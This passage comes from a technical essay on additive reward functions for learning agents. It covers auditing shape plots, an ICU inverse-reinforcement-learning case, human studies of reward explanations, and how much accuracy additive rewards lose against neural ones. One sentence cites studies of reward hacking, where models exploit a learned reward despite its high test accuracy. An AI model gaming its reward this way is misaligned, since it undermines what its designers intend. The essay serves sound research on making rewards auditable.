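and an input with the best value of every feature reaches this bound. The auditor can therefore maximise each component separately. With eight features and a grid of 100 values for each, this takes 8 × 100 = 800 evaluations. A reward without this structure has $100^8 = 10^{16}$ combinations on the same grid, which would take over 300 years to check at a million per second. *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models* (2015) uses the same shortcut to decide where to evaluate an unknown function next.

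The result is a short list of feature values that describes the agent's ideal outcome. If the delivery robot's ideal distance to the nearest person is zero, the auditor knows at once that the clearance component is wrong.

For a neural reward, an exhaustive search is practical only when there are few possible inputs. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open-source reward models to score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. They tried every token (a word or piece of a word) in each model's vocabulary, between about 128,000 and 256,000 answers per model. They found large differences between models trained for similar purposes, and unduly low scores for words that refer to some identity groups. Searching can therefore expose faults even when the reward has no components. But 128,000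 tokens give about 16 billion two-token answers, and for longer answers the researchers used a gradient-guided search, which can miss the highest-scoring answer.

Feature-by-feature search has two limits. First, the best combination may be impossible. Suppose the robot's reward favours low speeds and short trips. The search might return a speed of 1 metre per second and a duration of 20 seconds, but a 100-metre corridor takes 100 seconds at that speed. The total is then only an upper bound on the score of any real trip. To find the best real trip, the auditor has to search the trips that a simulator can produce. Second, if the reward accrues at every step, a reachable state with the highest reward may not be worth reaching, because the rewards along the way may be too low.

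The other limit is that searching each feature separately can fail when the reward has pairwise components. One way to write the delivery robot's reward is 2, plus 2 for going fast, minus 4 for going fast through a crowd. A search that uses only the single-feature components would choose fast and ignore crowding, so it could return a fast trip through a crowd, which has the lowest score in the table. The auditor has to search speed and crowding together. With eight features and one pair, this takes 100² + 6 × 100 = 10,600 evaluations, which is still very few.

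When two pairs share a feature, as when speed interacts with both crowding and load, the auditor can find the best crowding level and the best load separately for each of the 100 speeds. This takes 100 × (100 + 100) = 20,000 evaluations, compared with a million for all three features jointly. Binois and Wycoff mention message passing, which extends this idea to longer chains of pairs, but it doesn't reduce the number of evaluations if all 28 pairs of the eight features interact. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups* (2018) describes how keeping groups separate makes the search much simpler but restricts the functions that the model can represent.

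### A reward learned from intensive care

Chang and colleagues give the fullest published example of reading an additive reward, which they learned from records of how clinicians treat low blood pressure. They assumed that clinicians choose a treatment for the state it leaves the patient in, so the reward scores the next state rather than the current one.

Their method builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two models against each other. A policy chooses treatments, and a classifier tries to distinguish the clinicians' data from the policy's. The classifier's log-odds that a step came from a clinician are

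$$g(s') + h(s') - h(s) - \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of the treatment, $g$ is the reward and $h$ absorbs potential shaping. Both $g$ and $h$ are GAMs. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that if the true reward depends only on the state, this kind of method identifies it up to a constant.

The first test of the method used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and a true reward set by the researchers. This reward was a sum of functions, either curved or linear, of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. The learner received the simulator's true dynamics and 5,000 treatment histories from an optimal policy. The table shows the results with a discount factor of 0.9. "Return" is the total discounted true reward of each learned policy, and "error" is the distance between the learned and true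 shape plots.

| Learned reward | Return, curved truth | Error, curved truth | Return, linear truth | Error, linear truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −6.449 | 0.471 | 1.698 | 0.016 |
| GAM | −0.894 | 0.282 | 1.682 | 0.073 |
| Neural network | −0.947 | No plots | 1.687 | No plots |
| Expert | −0.883 | 0 | 1.708 | 0 |

The GAM came close to the expert in both cases, while the linear reward failed badly when the true reward was curved. But both true rewards were sums, so the simulation can't show how well the GAM would work with an interaction.

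A good return did not guarantee correct plots. When the true reward was linear and the discount factor was 0.5, the linear reward led to a return of 0.343, almost as high as the expert's 0.345. But its slope for glucose had the wrong sign, which watching the policy would not have revealed.

The real data came from 9,404 intensive-care stays, divided into two-hour windows. In each window, clinicians gave one of four levels of intravenous fluid and one of four levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward took 29 measurements of the patient, as predicted by a recurrent neural network for the next window. The policy trained on the linear reward chose the clinicians' treatment 74.8% of the time, and the one trained on the GAM reward 74.7%. Their shape plots were very different:

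| Measurement | GAM reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Rises slightly |
| Lactate (high in shock) | Drops above 2 | Rises |
| Level of consciousness | Rises | Falls |
| Body temperature | Highest at 36–38 °C | Rises throughout |
| Heart rate | Falls | Falls |
| Systolic pressure | Low at low pressure, still high near 200 | Falls throughout |

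The linear reward is higher for less conscious patients and for lower systolic pressure, even though the clinicians were treating low blood pressure. Chang and colleagues think the signs of correlated features flip to compensate for curves that a linear function can't represent.

The GAM's plots also revealed faults in the model. It gives a high reward to a systolic pressure of about 200, which Chang and colleagues attribute to trees staying flat where data run out. It also rewards a heart rate of 20 and low blood oxygen. Anyone who knows the normal values can spot these faults on the plots, and each plot shows which component to correct.

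Searching this reward one feature at a time could return a combination of values that no patient could have. Mean arterial pressure is roughly a third of the way from diastolic to systolic pressure, so a patient with a systolic pressure of 200 and a mean of 65 would need a diastolic pressure below zero.

### What agreement with guidelines proves

Nobody knows the clinicians' true reward, so Chang and colleagues compared the plots with clinical guidelines. They note that a policy can get good accuracy just by imitating the clinicians, so accuracy does not show that the learned reward is correct. Their method pulls the policy towards direct imitation early in training, and without this pull the GAM's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%.

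The guidelines are a better check, but not a strict one. Most of the normal ranges come from health websites for the general public, such as Healthline and WebMD. These ranges describe healthy people, whereas a clinician may accept an abnormal value in a very sick patient. For blood urea nitrogen, Chang and colleagues use a range of 2.1 to 8.5 and count the GAM's sharp drop near 8 as a match. That range is in millimoles per litre, but American hospitals usually report milligrams per decilitre, where the same range is about 6 to 24. If these records used the American unit, the drop falls inside the normal range and the match is a coincidence.

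They also decided how to interpret the plots after seeing them. When a curve agreed with the guidelines, they credited the GAM with recovering a clinical goal, and when it disagreed, they usually called the result an artefact. Some disagreements might reflect real goals, which an auditor would miss by treating every surprise as a fault. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension*, an earlier study of the same problem, argues that experts can use learned rewards to find goals they forgot to specify.

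The agreement is still evidence that the reward tracks patients' health. The linear reward matched the clinicians' actions equally well with many of its signs reversed, so matching the actions did not guarantee the right signs. For mean arterial pressure and lactate, the GAM also followed the shape of a reward that clinicians had designed by hand in earlier work. That reward is a closer guide to their goals than a normal range is. But almost any measure of health would favour conscious patients with normal temperatures, so the plots are much weaker evidence about what clinicians in particular want, such as how much low blood pressure they would accept to avoid a higher dose.

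Asking clinicians directly would be a stronger test. The auditor could show them two predicted outcomes that differ in one measurement and ask which they would rather achieve. If the reward is first-order, their answer tests only the component for that measurement.

### Faults that the plots don't show

A plot can't show a feature that the reward leaves out. The intensive-care reward scores only the patient's measurements, so it can't penalise a high dose in itself. The policy trained on it prescribed higher doses than the clinicians did. Chang and colleagues suggest that the prediction model's predicted outcomes may change only at higher doses. The lack of a penalty for treatment is another possible explanation, and the 29 shape plots can't distinguish between the two.

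A reward can still depend on a feature that was left out or has a flat curve. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* compares two GAMs that predict reoffending with nearly equal accuracy. One showed a clear effect of race and the other almost none, but the researchers warn that correlated features may be carrying the effect in the second model. Removing race from the first model raised its overall error by only 0.1%. The auditor has to compare the scores of different groups to check for this, because a missing or flat curve won't show it.

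The features themselves can also be hard to interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward for language models from features that a second network extracts from the model's internal activity. A designer can change the reward by editing the features' weights, but first has to work out what each feature responds to. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the intermediate scores on human labels for named concepts. This gives each score a meaning, but a score labelled "honesty" may still respond to something else, such as a confident tone.

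The auditor can test such features by changing their inputs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of neural rewards this way. It adds an attribute to a response or removes it, then checks whether the reward moves in the predicted direction. For a delivery robot that estimates crowding from camera images, the auditor could put posters of people on the walls of an empty corridor. If the estimate rises, the "crowding" label on the shape plot is misleading.

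Predicted inputs add another source of error. In the intensive-care study, the classifier compared recorded measurements from the clinicians' data with predicted ones from the policy. Predictions are often less extreme than real measurements, so the classifier may have learned to treat extreme values as a sign of real data. That could explain some of the GAM's odd rewards, such as the one for a heart rate of 20. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) scores imagined videos of a robot's actions. It handles this kind of risk with a separate model, trained on real executions of the same actions to predict when the reward is too high.

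Correcting one component by hand can make the total reward wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's reward includes the number of people nearby and the noise level, which are nearly always high together. The fit gives +2 for many people and −6 for loud noise, so a busy corridor gets the correct total of −4. An auditor sees that the curve for people has the wrong sign and flattens it to zero. Busy corridors now get −6. The designer should instead refit the whole reward with the constraint that the curve for people never rises. The noise component then shrinks to about −4, and the total is right again.

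Wang and colleagues' tool lists the features whose distribution is most unusual among the patients an edit affects. When they removed the model's drop in risk after age 100, the tool showed that the edit mainly affected women, who live longer on average. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the model misclassified two more of the 28 affected patients. The auditor should therefore check each edit on the cases it changes, then repeat the search for the highest-scoring inputs, since the edit may have changed which inputs score highest.

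## Whether people understand decomposed rewards better

An audit of shape plots works only if people read the plots correctly and notice what is wrong. Researchers could test this by planting a fault in a reward and seeing who finds it.

### A trial that could settle the question

The researchers would need a task with a known true reward, such as the delivery robot in a simulator. They would fit an additive reward and a neural reward to the same comparisons and check that both predict new answers equally well. Then they would add the same faulty term to both, for example 3 extra points whenever the robot passes within half a metre of someone. This term would change the clearance component of the additive reward, while code that participants can't see would add it to the neural reward's output.

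Everyone could enter any trip and see its score. The four groups would differ in what else they get:

| Reward | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Additive | Shape plots and two-way charts |
| Additive | None |
| Neural | Plots of the average score at each value of a feature |
| Neural | The best available tools for explaining networks |

The two additive groups have the same function, so any difference between them comes from the plots. If people do just as well with average-effect plots of a network, the reward doesn't need to be a sum.

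The comparison is fair only if the last group has good tools. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose biases in a neural reward and refine them step by step. The paper reports that a leading open-weight reward model often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. Anyone auditing a neural reward today could run such a search.

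Some planted faults should involve one feature and others a pair. Some rewards should have no fault, because otherwise a participant who reports faults everywhere would look successful. The main measures would be how many people name the right features and how long they take. Anyone who runs out of time should count as having missed the fault, since leaving them out would make a confusing display look fast. Participants should also predict which of two trips scores higher and say what they would change.

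If 40% of people find the fault using one display and 60% find it using another, a trial needs nearly 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people understand an additive reward and an equally accurate neural one. In the closest experiments, people describe an agent, predict its actions or read the plots of a GAM. Methods for explaining neural rewards often have not been tested on people either. For instance, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* leaves its user study to future work.

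### Reward bars in a strategy game

In the closest experiment, an agent plays a simple strategy game in which it attacks one of four objects at each decision. It gains or loses six types of points, for example by damaging an enemy fort or a friendly one. For each type, a separate neural network predicts the future points, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. The terms of this sum are types of future reward instead of functions of single features.

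In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 14 of these decisions to 124 people with no AI training. After each decision, some people saw reward bars, which show the predicted points of each type for each action. Others saw saliency maps, both, or neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent makes decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

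Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars also made a significant difference in a comparison of everyone who saw them, with or without saliency maps, against everyone else (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave p = 0.086.

The most relevant result concerns a real fault in the agent. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its own side at random to explore. It therefore learned to expect large penalties for harming friends, even from actions aimed at enemies. After training, it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option, so the fault was hard to spot by watching it play. Eight people described the fault, all of whom had seen the reward bars.

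If half of the participants saw the bars, the probability that only people in that group would mention the fault by chance is about 0.3%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers looked at 18 features of the descriptions and singled out four that differed between groups. Most people who saw the bars didn't mention the fault, although nobody had asked them to look for one. Still, the result fits the case for decomposition, because the fault was in one term of the sum and only people who could see that term found it.

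The bars were less useful for predicting the agent's next action. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At another, everyone with only the reward bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health mattered there, and reward bars, unlike shape plots, don't show how a feature such as health affects the prediction.

The bars also took effort to use. The journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), reports that people who saw them found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

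### Showing people the reward itself

Reward bars show an agent's predictions, whereas an auditor reads the reward function directly. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests of whether someone understands a reward:

1. Describe how the robot makes decisions.
2. Pick out the features that the robot uses, and say how much each one matters.
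3. Choose the best of several trajectories.
4. Demonstrate the best behaviour.

They score the demonstration by dividing the reward it earns by the best possible reward. If the best trip earns 20 points and the person's trip earns 15, the score is 0.75. Choosing between trajectories is close to the prediction task in the trial above, but none of the four tests requires people to find a fault.

They also planned to compare six kinds of explanation, from a complete list of features and weights to demonstrations of the robot's behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments of this kind. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and had a higher workload. Showing them the reward directly worked well however many features it had. The next best approach was abstraction, which can mean merging several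 features into a broader one. For complex rewards, abstraction was also associated with a lower workload.

This is encouraging for additive rewards, because a designer can show a reward directly only if people can read its terms. But Sanneman and Shah planned their work around linear rewards, where each term is a single weight. A curve is harder to read than a weight, and a two-way chart is harder still. Linear rewards are also already additive, so comparing explanations of them can't show whether people would do worse with a network.

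Sanneman and Tucker (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, gave people abstractions of a reward that distorted it to different degrees. The more distorted the abstraction, the worse people were at ranking the features and demonstrating the best behaviour. A designer who hides the small components of an additive reward to save the reader's time makes a similar trade between understanding and effort.

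People without AI training seem able to work with rewards that are sums of a few terms. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) used rewards that add up one number for each fact that is true of the current state. Participants predicted behaviour about equally well from goals and from rewards, although the researchers had expected them to do better with goals. Participants still strongly preferred goals, so which format people prefer is a poor measure of which one they understand. The study did not compare additive rewards with non-additive ones.

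### Reading shape plots

Experiments with GAMs are closer to an auditor's work with curves, although their models predict outcomes instead of scoring behaviour. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed twelve clinicians eight components of a medical GAM. The clinicians judged whether statements about the plots were true or false, and got 83% right. Guessing would get 50%, so someone who knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same as the clinicians. They typically said they were certain they understood the plots, and they had more trouble with more complex plots.

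People must be able to read a plot to find a fault in it, but the clinicians didn't have to find one. Given a statement such as "risk rises after 60", a reader knows which part of the curve to look at, whereas an auditor has to decide where to look.

Data scientists did worse when they had to look for problems themselves. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools, including a popular GAM package, to look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed another 197. Few participants could accurately describe what the visualisations showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Professional experience building models therefore doesn't alone make someone a reliable auditor.

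In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) asked whether people do better with a generalized additive model (GAM) that suits them. They trained 92 GAMs with similar accuracy to predict bicycle rentals from up to five features. The GAMs differed in which features they left out, how many interactions they had, how fine the steps in their curves were, and whether a curve had to keep rising or falling. Of the 108 participants, all with management experience, 53 got a GAM that an algorithm chose using their ratings, and 55 got one at random. Everyone then wrote five insights for a manager.

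The personalised group averaged 1.82 out of 6 for insight quality, and the other group averaged 1.88. Both groups rated the models as very useful, even though most of their insights only described the plots. That people find a GAM useful is therefore weak evidence that they have learned much from it.

The algorithm chose 44 different GAMs for the 53 people, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as a sign that people have different needs. But 53 random picks from 92 models would give about 40 different ones, so the count alone is very weak evidence. They also found that each person's ratings were fairly consistent, which is better evidence. Either way, equally accurate rewards can lead to different behaviour in rare situations, so an auditor's taste is a bad reason to choose one of them for an agent.

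Some rewards come with written descriptions instead of plots. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a study in which 15 people used a description of an objective, a scoring rubric and some examples to score a language model's responses. Across 400 judgments, their scores correlated at 0.497 with a model's scores, so one set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other.

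### When transparency makes errors harder to notice

The strongest evidence against assuming that visible structure helps comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference had to come from what people could see.

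People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its weights were less able to notice and correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

Linear models are additive, so this result applies to additive rewards more directly than most evidence about networks does. It suggests that predicting and finding faults are separate skills, and that a display can improve one while making the other worse. The trial therefore needs a group that gets the additive reward without its plots.

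The experiment still differs from an audit in two ways. First, the mistake was in the output for one unusual apartment, whereas an audit looks for a fault in the function itself. If a reward gives extra points for passing within half a metre of someone, the shape plot for clearance has a visible bump, which the reader can see without finding a trip that triggers it. Second, the participants checked the model only as part of estimating prices, while an auditor has no other task and can spend hours on it. Both differences should make plots more useful in an audit, but nobody has measured how much.

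### How many components a reader can handle

These experiments used far fewer components than many real rewards have:

| Experiment | What readers saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Six reward types for each of four actions | Better descriptions of the agent, but more mental demand |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | Eight components | 83% of judgments correct |
| Rosenberger and colleagues | Three to five features, one to three interactions | Insights scored under 2 out of 6 |
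| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Two or eight weights | People simulated the two-feature model better |

None of these studies gives a maximum number of components, and their results conflict less than they seem to. The clinicians could consider each plot separately because each statement concerned only one component, but estimating an apartment's price from eight weights requires combining all eight. The number of components a reader can handle therefore depends on the question.

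An auditor can easily compare two outcomes under an additive reward if they differ in only one feature, even when the reward has 29 features, as the intensive-care reward does. If the outcomes differ in every feature, the auditor has to add up 29 values for each. People can compare only five or six features in their heads, so a computer should do the addition.

Auditors may also tire and miss faults as they work through a long list of plots, which none of these experiments measured. Suppose an auditor has a 90% chance of noticing a fault in the first plot and a 50% chance by the thirtieth. If everyone sees the plots in the same order, faults in the last components will be missed far more often. Researchers could test this by shuffling the plots, and auditors could guard against it by dividing the plots among several people.

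### Following a procedure, and fixing what it finds

The procedure people follow when reviewing an agent may matter as much as the explanation they see. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a strategy game to find faults in an agent that plays it. Everyone could see a full explanation of the agent's reasoning. One group also followed a procedure adapted from the US Army's reviews of training exercises. For each decision, they reviewed what was supposed to happen, identified what did happen, explained why, and wrote down what they had learned.

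On average, people who followed the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, and they located faults more precisely. The explanations showed the agent's search through possible moves, so the experiment did not test additive rewards. But it supports asking experts to write down the curve they expect before they see the plot. Every group in the trial also has to follow the same procedure, since a difference this large could easily hide the effect of the plots.

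*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied how people correct a fault after it is found, using a robot arm that carries a mug across a table. The robot's reward was a weighted sum of four features, such as the distance to a laptop, and the first demonstrations it received contained too little information about one of them. Twelve people gave further demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's attempt, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

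When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible rewards. In the other two conditions, the learned reward got slightly worse. But in the naming condition alone, the researchers had also set the learning algorithm to give the named feature more weight. When they used the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). With only twelve people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

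The participants' own accounts are more informative about decomposition. After watching the robot's attempt, they often focused on the wrong feature, even though they knew all four objectives. Once the robot named the right feature, nearly all of them focused on it. Watching behaviour was therefore a poor way to work out which part of the reward needed attention. However, the robot always named the right feature, whereas an auditor has to find it on the plots.

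Naming the feature did not noticeably change people's workload, while reward bars in the strategy game increased mental demand. The tasks are too different to compare directly. A designer could still try the same approach in an audit, using error bands and failed predictions to choose which component the auditor sees first.

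## Measuring the loss of accuracy against neural rewards

To measure how much accuracy an additive reward loses against a neural one, a designer can fit three rewards to the same training comparisons: a first-order reward, one that also has pairwise components, and a neural network. Each should get the same number of tuning attempts. The test comparisons should involve trips that are absent from the training data, because a flexible model can memorise individual trips.

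The designer then takes four measurements:

1. Accuracy on held-out answers, which is how often people chose the option with the higher reward.
2. Calibration, which is whether people choose an option about 90% of the time when the reward predicts 90%.
3. Accuracy on new combinations of features, after leaving every comparison with those combinations out of the training data.
4. The true return of a policy trained on each reward, which is how well the agent does by the standard of what people actually want.

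The last measurement requires a simulator with a known true reward, like the sepsis simulator, where every true reward was a sum. Without one, the designer can show people trips by the different agents and ask which they prefer. Policy training varies from run to run, so each reward needs several training runs.

### How good accuracy can hide a bad policy

Suppose the delivery robot's designer asks many people whether the robot should go fast or slow, and 98% of the questions are about clear corridors. People answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. A first-order reward fitted to the pooled answers assigns a higher value to going fast. A reward with a joint component for speed and crowding correctly represents people's preferences in both clear and crowded corridors. The robot then chooses its speed but not its corridor.

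| Measurement | First-order reward | Reward with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 86.6% | 88.1% |
| Predicted choice of "fast", all corridors (true value 86.6%) | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Predicted choice of "fast", crowded corridors (true value 11.9%) | 86.6% | 11.9% |
| True reward per trip if 2% of corridors are crowded | 3.92 | 3.96 |
| True reward per trip if 90% of corridors are crowded | 0.4 | 2.2 |

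The first-order reward loses only 1.5 points of accuracy, and its calibration over all corridors is perfect. But in a busy building, its agent speeds through every crowd and earns less than a fifth as much as the other agent. Even a robot that always went slowly would earn 2 points per trip.

Accuracy misses this because it weights each situation by how often it appears in the test set, while an agent may spend its time in different situations. Accuracy also counts every wrong answer equally, whether the mistake is trivial or dangerous. The literature review in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) makes a similar point about language models, citing studies of reward hacking which show that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee good results once a model trains on the reward.

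The reverse can happen too. A reward that misranks two terrible trips loses accuracy, but the agent may never consider either of them.

The designer can learn more from the test answers by looking at those where the two rewards disagree. With 1,000 test answers, the example has about 20 disagreements, all about crowded corridors, and people side with the pairwise reward in about 18 of them. This is much easier to interpret than a difference of 1.5 points. Knowing the best possible accuracy also helps. It is 88.1% here because people's answers are noisy, and the designer can estimate it by asking several people the same question.

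Testing on new combinations of features can favour either the additive or the neural reward. If the true reward is a sum of single-feature terms, a first-order reward should do well, as the additive GP did when it predicted a peak far from its L-shaped training data. But if the delivery robot's training data leaves out crowded corridors, the first-order reward wrongly favours speed there too, and adding a pair term reduces this mistake without removing it. A neural network may or may not make the same mistake, depending on how it extrapolates. None of the three models can learn a preference that is missing from the data, so this test measures whether their assumptions suit the problem.

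### What the restriction saves

An additive reward can learn from much less data, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a learner estimates a function of $m$ features at some point by averaging the $n$ data points that fall in a window of width $h$ around it. If the function is twice-smooth, meaning that its second derivatives are bounded, blurring over the window adds a squared error proportional to $h^4$. The window contains about $nh^m$ data points, so noise adds an error proportional to $1/(nh^m)$. The two errors balance at $h = n^{-1/(4+m)}$, and the total squared error then falls at the rate

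$$n^{-4/(4+m)}.$$

With eight features and no restriction, $m = 8$ and the rate is $n^{-1/3}$. The statistician Charles Stone proved in the 1980s that an additive fit can reach the single-feature rate, $n^{-4/5}$, however many features there are. If pairs of features can interact, $m = 2$ and the rate is $n^{-2/3}$.

| Largest component | Rate for squared error | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
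|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | $n^{-4/5}$ | 2.4 times as much | 18 times as much |
| Two features | $n^{-2/3}$ | 2.8 times as much | 32 times as much |
| Eight features | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

Most of the saving in data remains when the designer allows interactions between pairs of features. Each component adds its own error, however, and eight features have 28 pairs. Reaching the same error takes more comparisons than numerical scores, though the error should fall with the same exponents as data grows if the rewards are bounded.

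The rate for eight features describes the hardest twice-smooth functions. A neural network may learn faster if the true reward has a simple structure that the network can find, so the table shows what the designer can rely on rather than how a particular network will perform.

The restriction can also save computation. For an ordinary squared-exponential kernel with $D$ normally distributed features, the number of inducing points that a sparse GP needs grows roughly as $(\ln N)^D$, where $N$ is the number of data points. Lu and colleagues point out that if each component has at most two features, the number grows as the number of feature pairs times $(\ln N)^2$. For eight features and 10,000 data points, the first formula gives 52 million and the second gives 2,400. Both formulas leave out constants, so neither figure is a practical recommendation, but 52 million is far more than the number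 of data points. On the pumadyn robot-arm data, their kernel reached a given error with fewer inducing points than the alternatives.

### The error that more data can't remove

If the true reward has interactions, a first-order fit converges to the wrong function. When the designer asks about speed equally often in clear and crowded corridors, the first-order reward predicts that 50% of people will choose "fast" in a clear corridor, but 88% actually do. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the predicted log-odds from 0.2 to 0.02, but the prediction stays around 50%.

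The average log-likelihood reveals this error, since it is −0.69 nats per answer for the first-order reward and −0.37 for the true one. Calibration over all corridors doesn't reveal it because half of all the answers really are "fast", so the designer should report the average log-likelihood alongside calibration.

Whether the restriction is worth it depends on the size of this permanent error and the amount of data. As a rough illustration, suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 and an unrestricted fit with eight features and $n$ data points has a squared error of exactly $n^{-1/3}$. Suppose also that the first-order fit has an error of $n^{-4/5}$ plus the variance due to interactions. The first-order fit is then more accurate up to about a million data points if interactions account for 1% of the variance, but only up to about 900 if they account for 10%.

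Designers can't determine these constants from their own data, but the illustration shows why a first-order reward may outperform other rewards with a few hundred comparisons and underperform them with a few hundred thousand. Repeating the four measurements on a quarter, half and all of the training answers shows which reward is still improving. If the first-order reward has stopped improving while the pairwise one hasn't, the interactions probably matter.

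### Evidence from ordinary prediction tasks

The experiments with GP rewards on robots had no first-order baseline, so ordinary regression and classification give better evidence. In 2011, Duvenaud and colleagues tested first-order GPs against joint GPs and GPs that included every order of interaction. The table shows their mean squared error in regression, averaged over ten splits of the data:

| Dataset | Linear | First-order GP | Joint GP | GP with all orders |
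|---|---|---|---|---|
| bach | 1.031 | 1.259 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| pumadyn | 0.641 | 0.598 | 0.317 | 0.316 |
| servo | 0.523 | 0.281 | 0.126 | 0.110 |
| housing | 0.289 | 0.161 | 0.092 | 0.102 |
| concrete | 0.404 | 0.149 | 0.157 | 0.089 |

The first-order GP lost the most accuracy on bach, where its error was 28 times that of the joint GP and higher than that of a linear model. On pumadyn, its nonlinear curves made it hardly better than the linear model. On concrete, however, the first-order GP slightly beat the joint GP, and the GP with every order beat both, so a joint kernel isn't always the best way to represent interactions.

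In classification, by contrast, the first-order GP had a lower average error than the joint GP on four of six datasets. It did best relative to the joint GP on heart disease, where it misclassified 16.8% of cases against 20.6%, and worst on radar signals from the ionosphere, where it misclassified 8.5% against 6.8%. Its likelihoods were better on the same four datasets.

A likely reason is that a yes-or-no label contains less information than a number. A classifier only has to be on the right side of the boundary, so it can get the size of an effect badly wrong without losing accuracy. A flexible model also has more opportunity to fit noise. Preference answers are yes-or-no labels too, so the same may happen with rewards. But the agent maximises the underlying function, and its behaviour can depend on errors that classification accuracy does not measure. The large losses in regression are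 therefore at least as relevant to a reward designer as the small ones in classification.

#### Newer comparisons

Lu and colleagues compared their orthogonal additive kernel with seven other methods on 24 regression and 29 classification datasets. One of the others was a neural network:

| Measurement | Orthogonal kernel | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression error, average (lower is better) | 0.475 | 0.445 | 0.455 |
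| Regression error, median | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.343 |
| Classification accuracy, average | 87.2% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Classification log-likelihood, average (higher is better) | −0.267 | −0.306 | −0.283 |

In regression, the additive kernel's average root mean squared error was 7% higher than the network's, but the two had the same average rank across the datasets. In classification, the additive kernel was slightly more accurate and predicted probabilities better.

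These results are encouraging for additive models with interactions, but they provide little evidence about first-order ones, because the kernel could include interactions. The network used the default settings of a popular software library, so a carefully tuned network might have done better.

Lu and colleagues ran a larger test, against stronger competitors, on five million simulated particle collisions. They limited each component of their additive model to at most two features and measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The model needed only ten components, five of which used pairs of features, to reach its best score of 0.865. Earlier work had reported 0.867 for a neural network and 0.856 for a version with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With that much data, stopping at pairs lowered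 the AUC by about 0.002 compared with the better network.

The broadest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), covers only interpretable models. It tests twelve different methods on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. The paper's count of sixteen includes four methods twice, because they are used for both regression (nine methods) and classification (seven).

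In regression, explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs built from boosted trees, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close, and the difference in raw scores wasn't statistically significant. Linear models were near the bottom. In classification, explainable boosting machines had a small lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other models' scores overlapped.

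The study has no black-box baseline, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. However, Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of GAMs by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the idea that readable models must be less accurate. An earlier study found that another kind of GAM often beat explainable boosting, and Billa and colleagues attribute this to that study having set the number of interactions in explainable boosting to zero.

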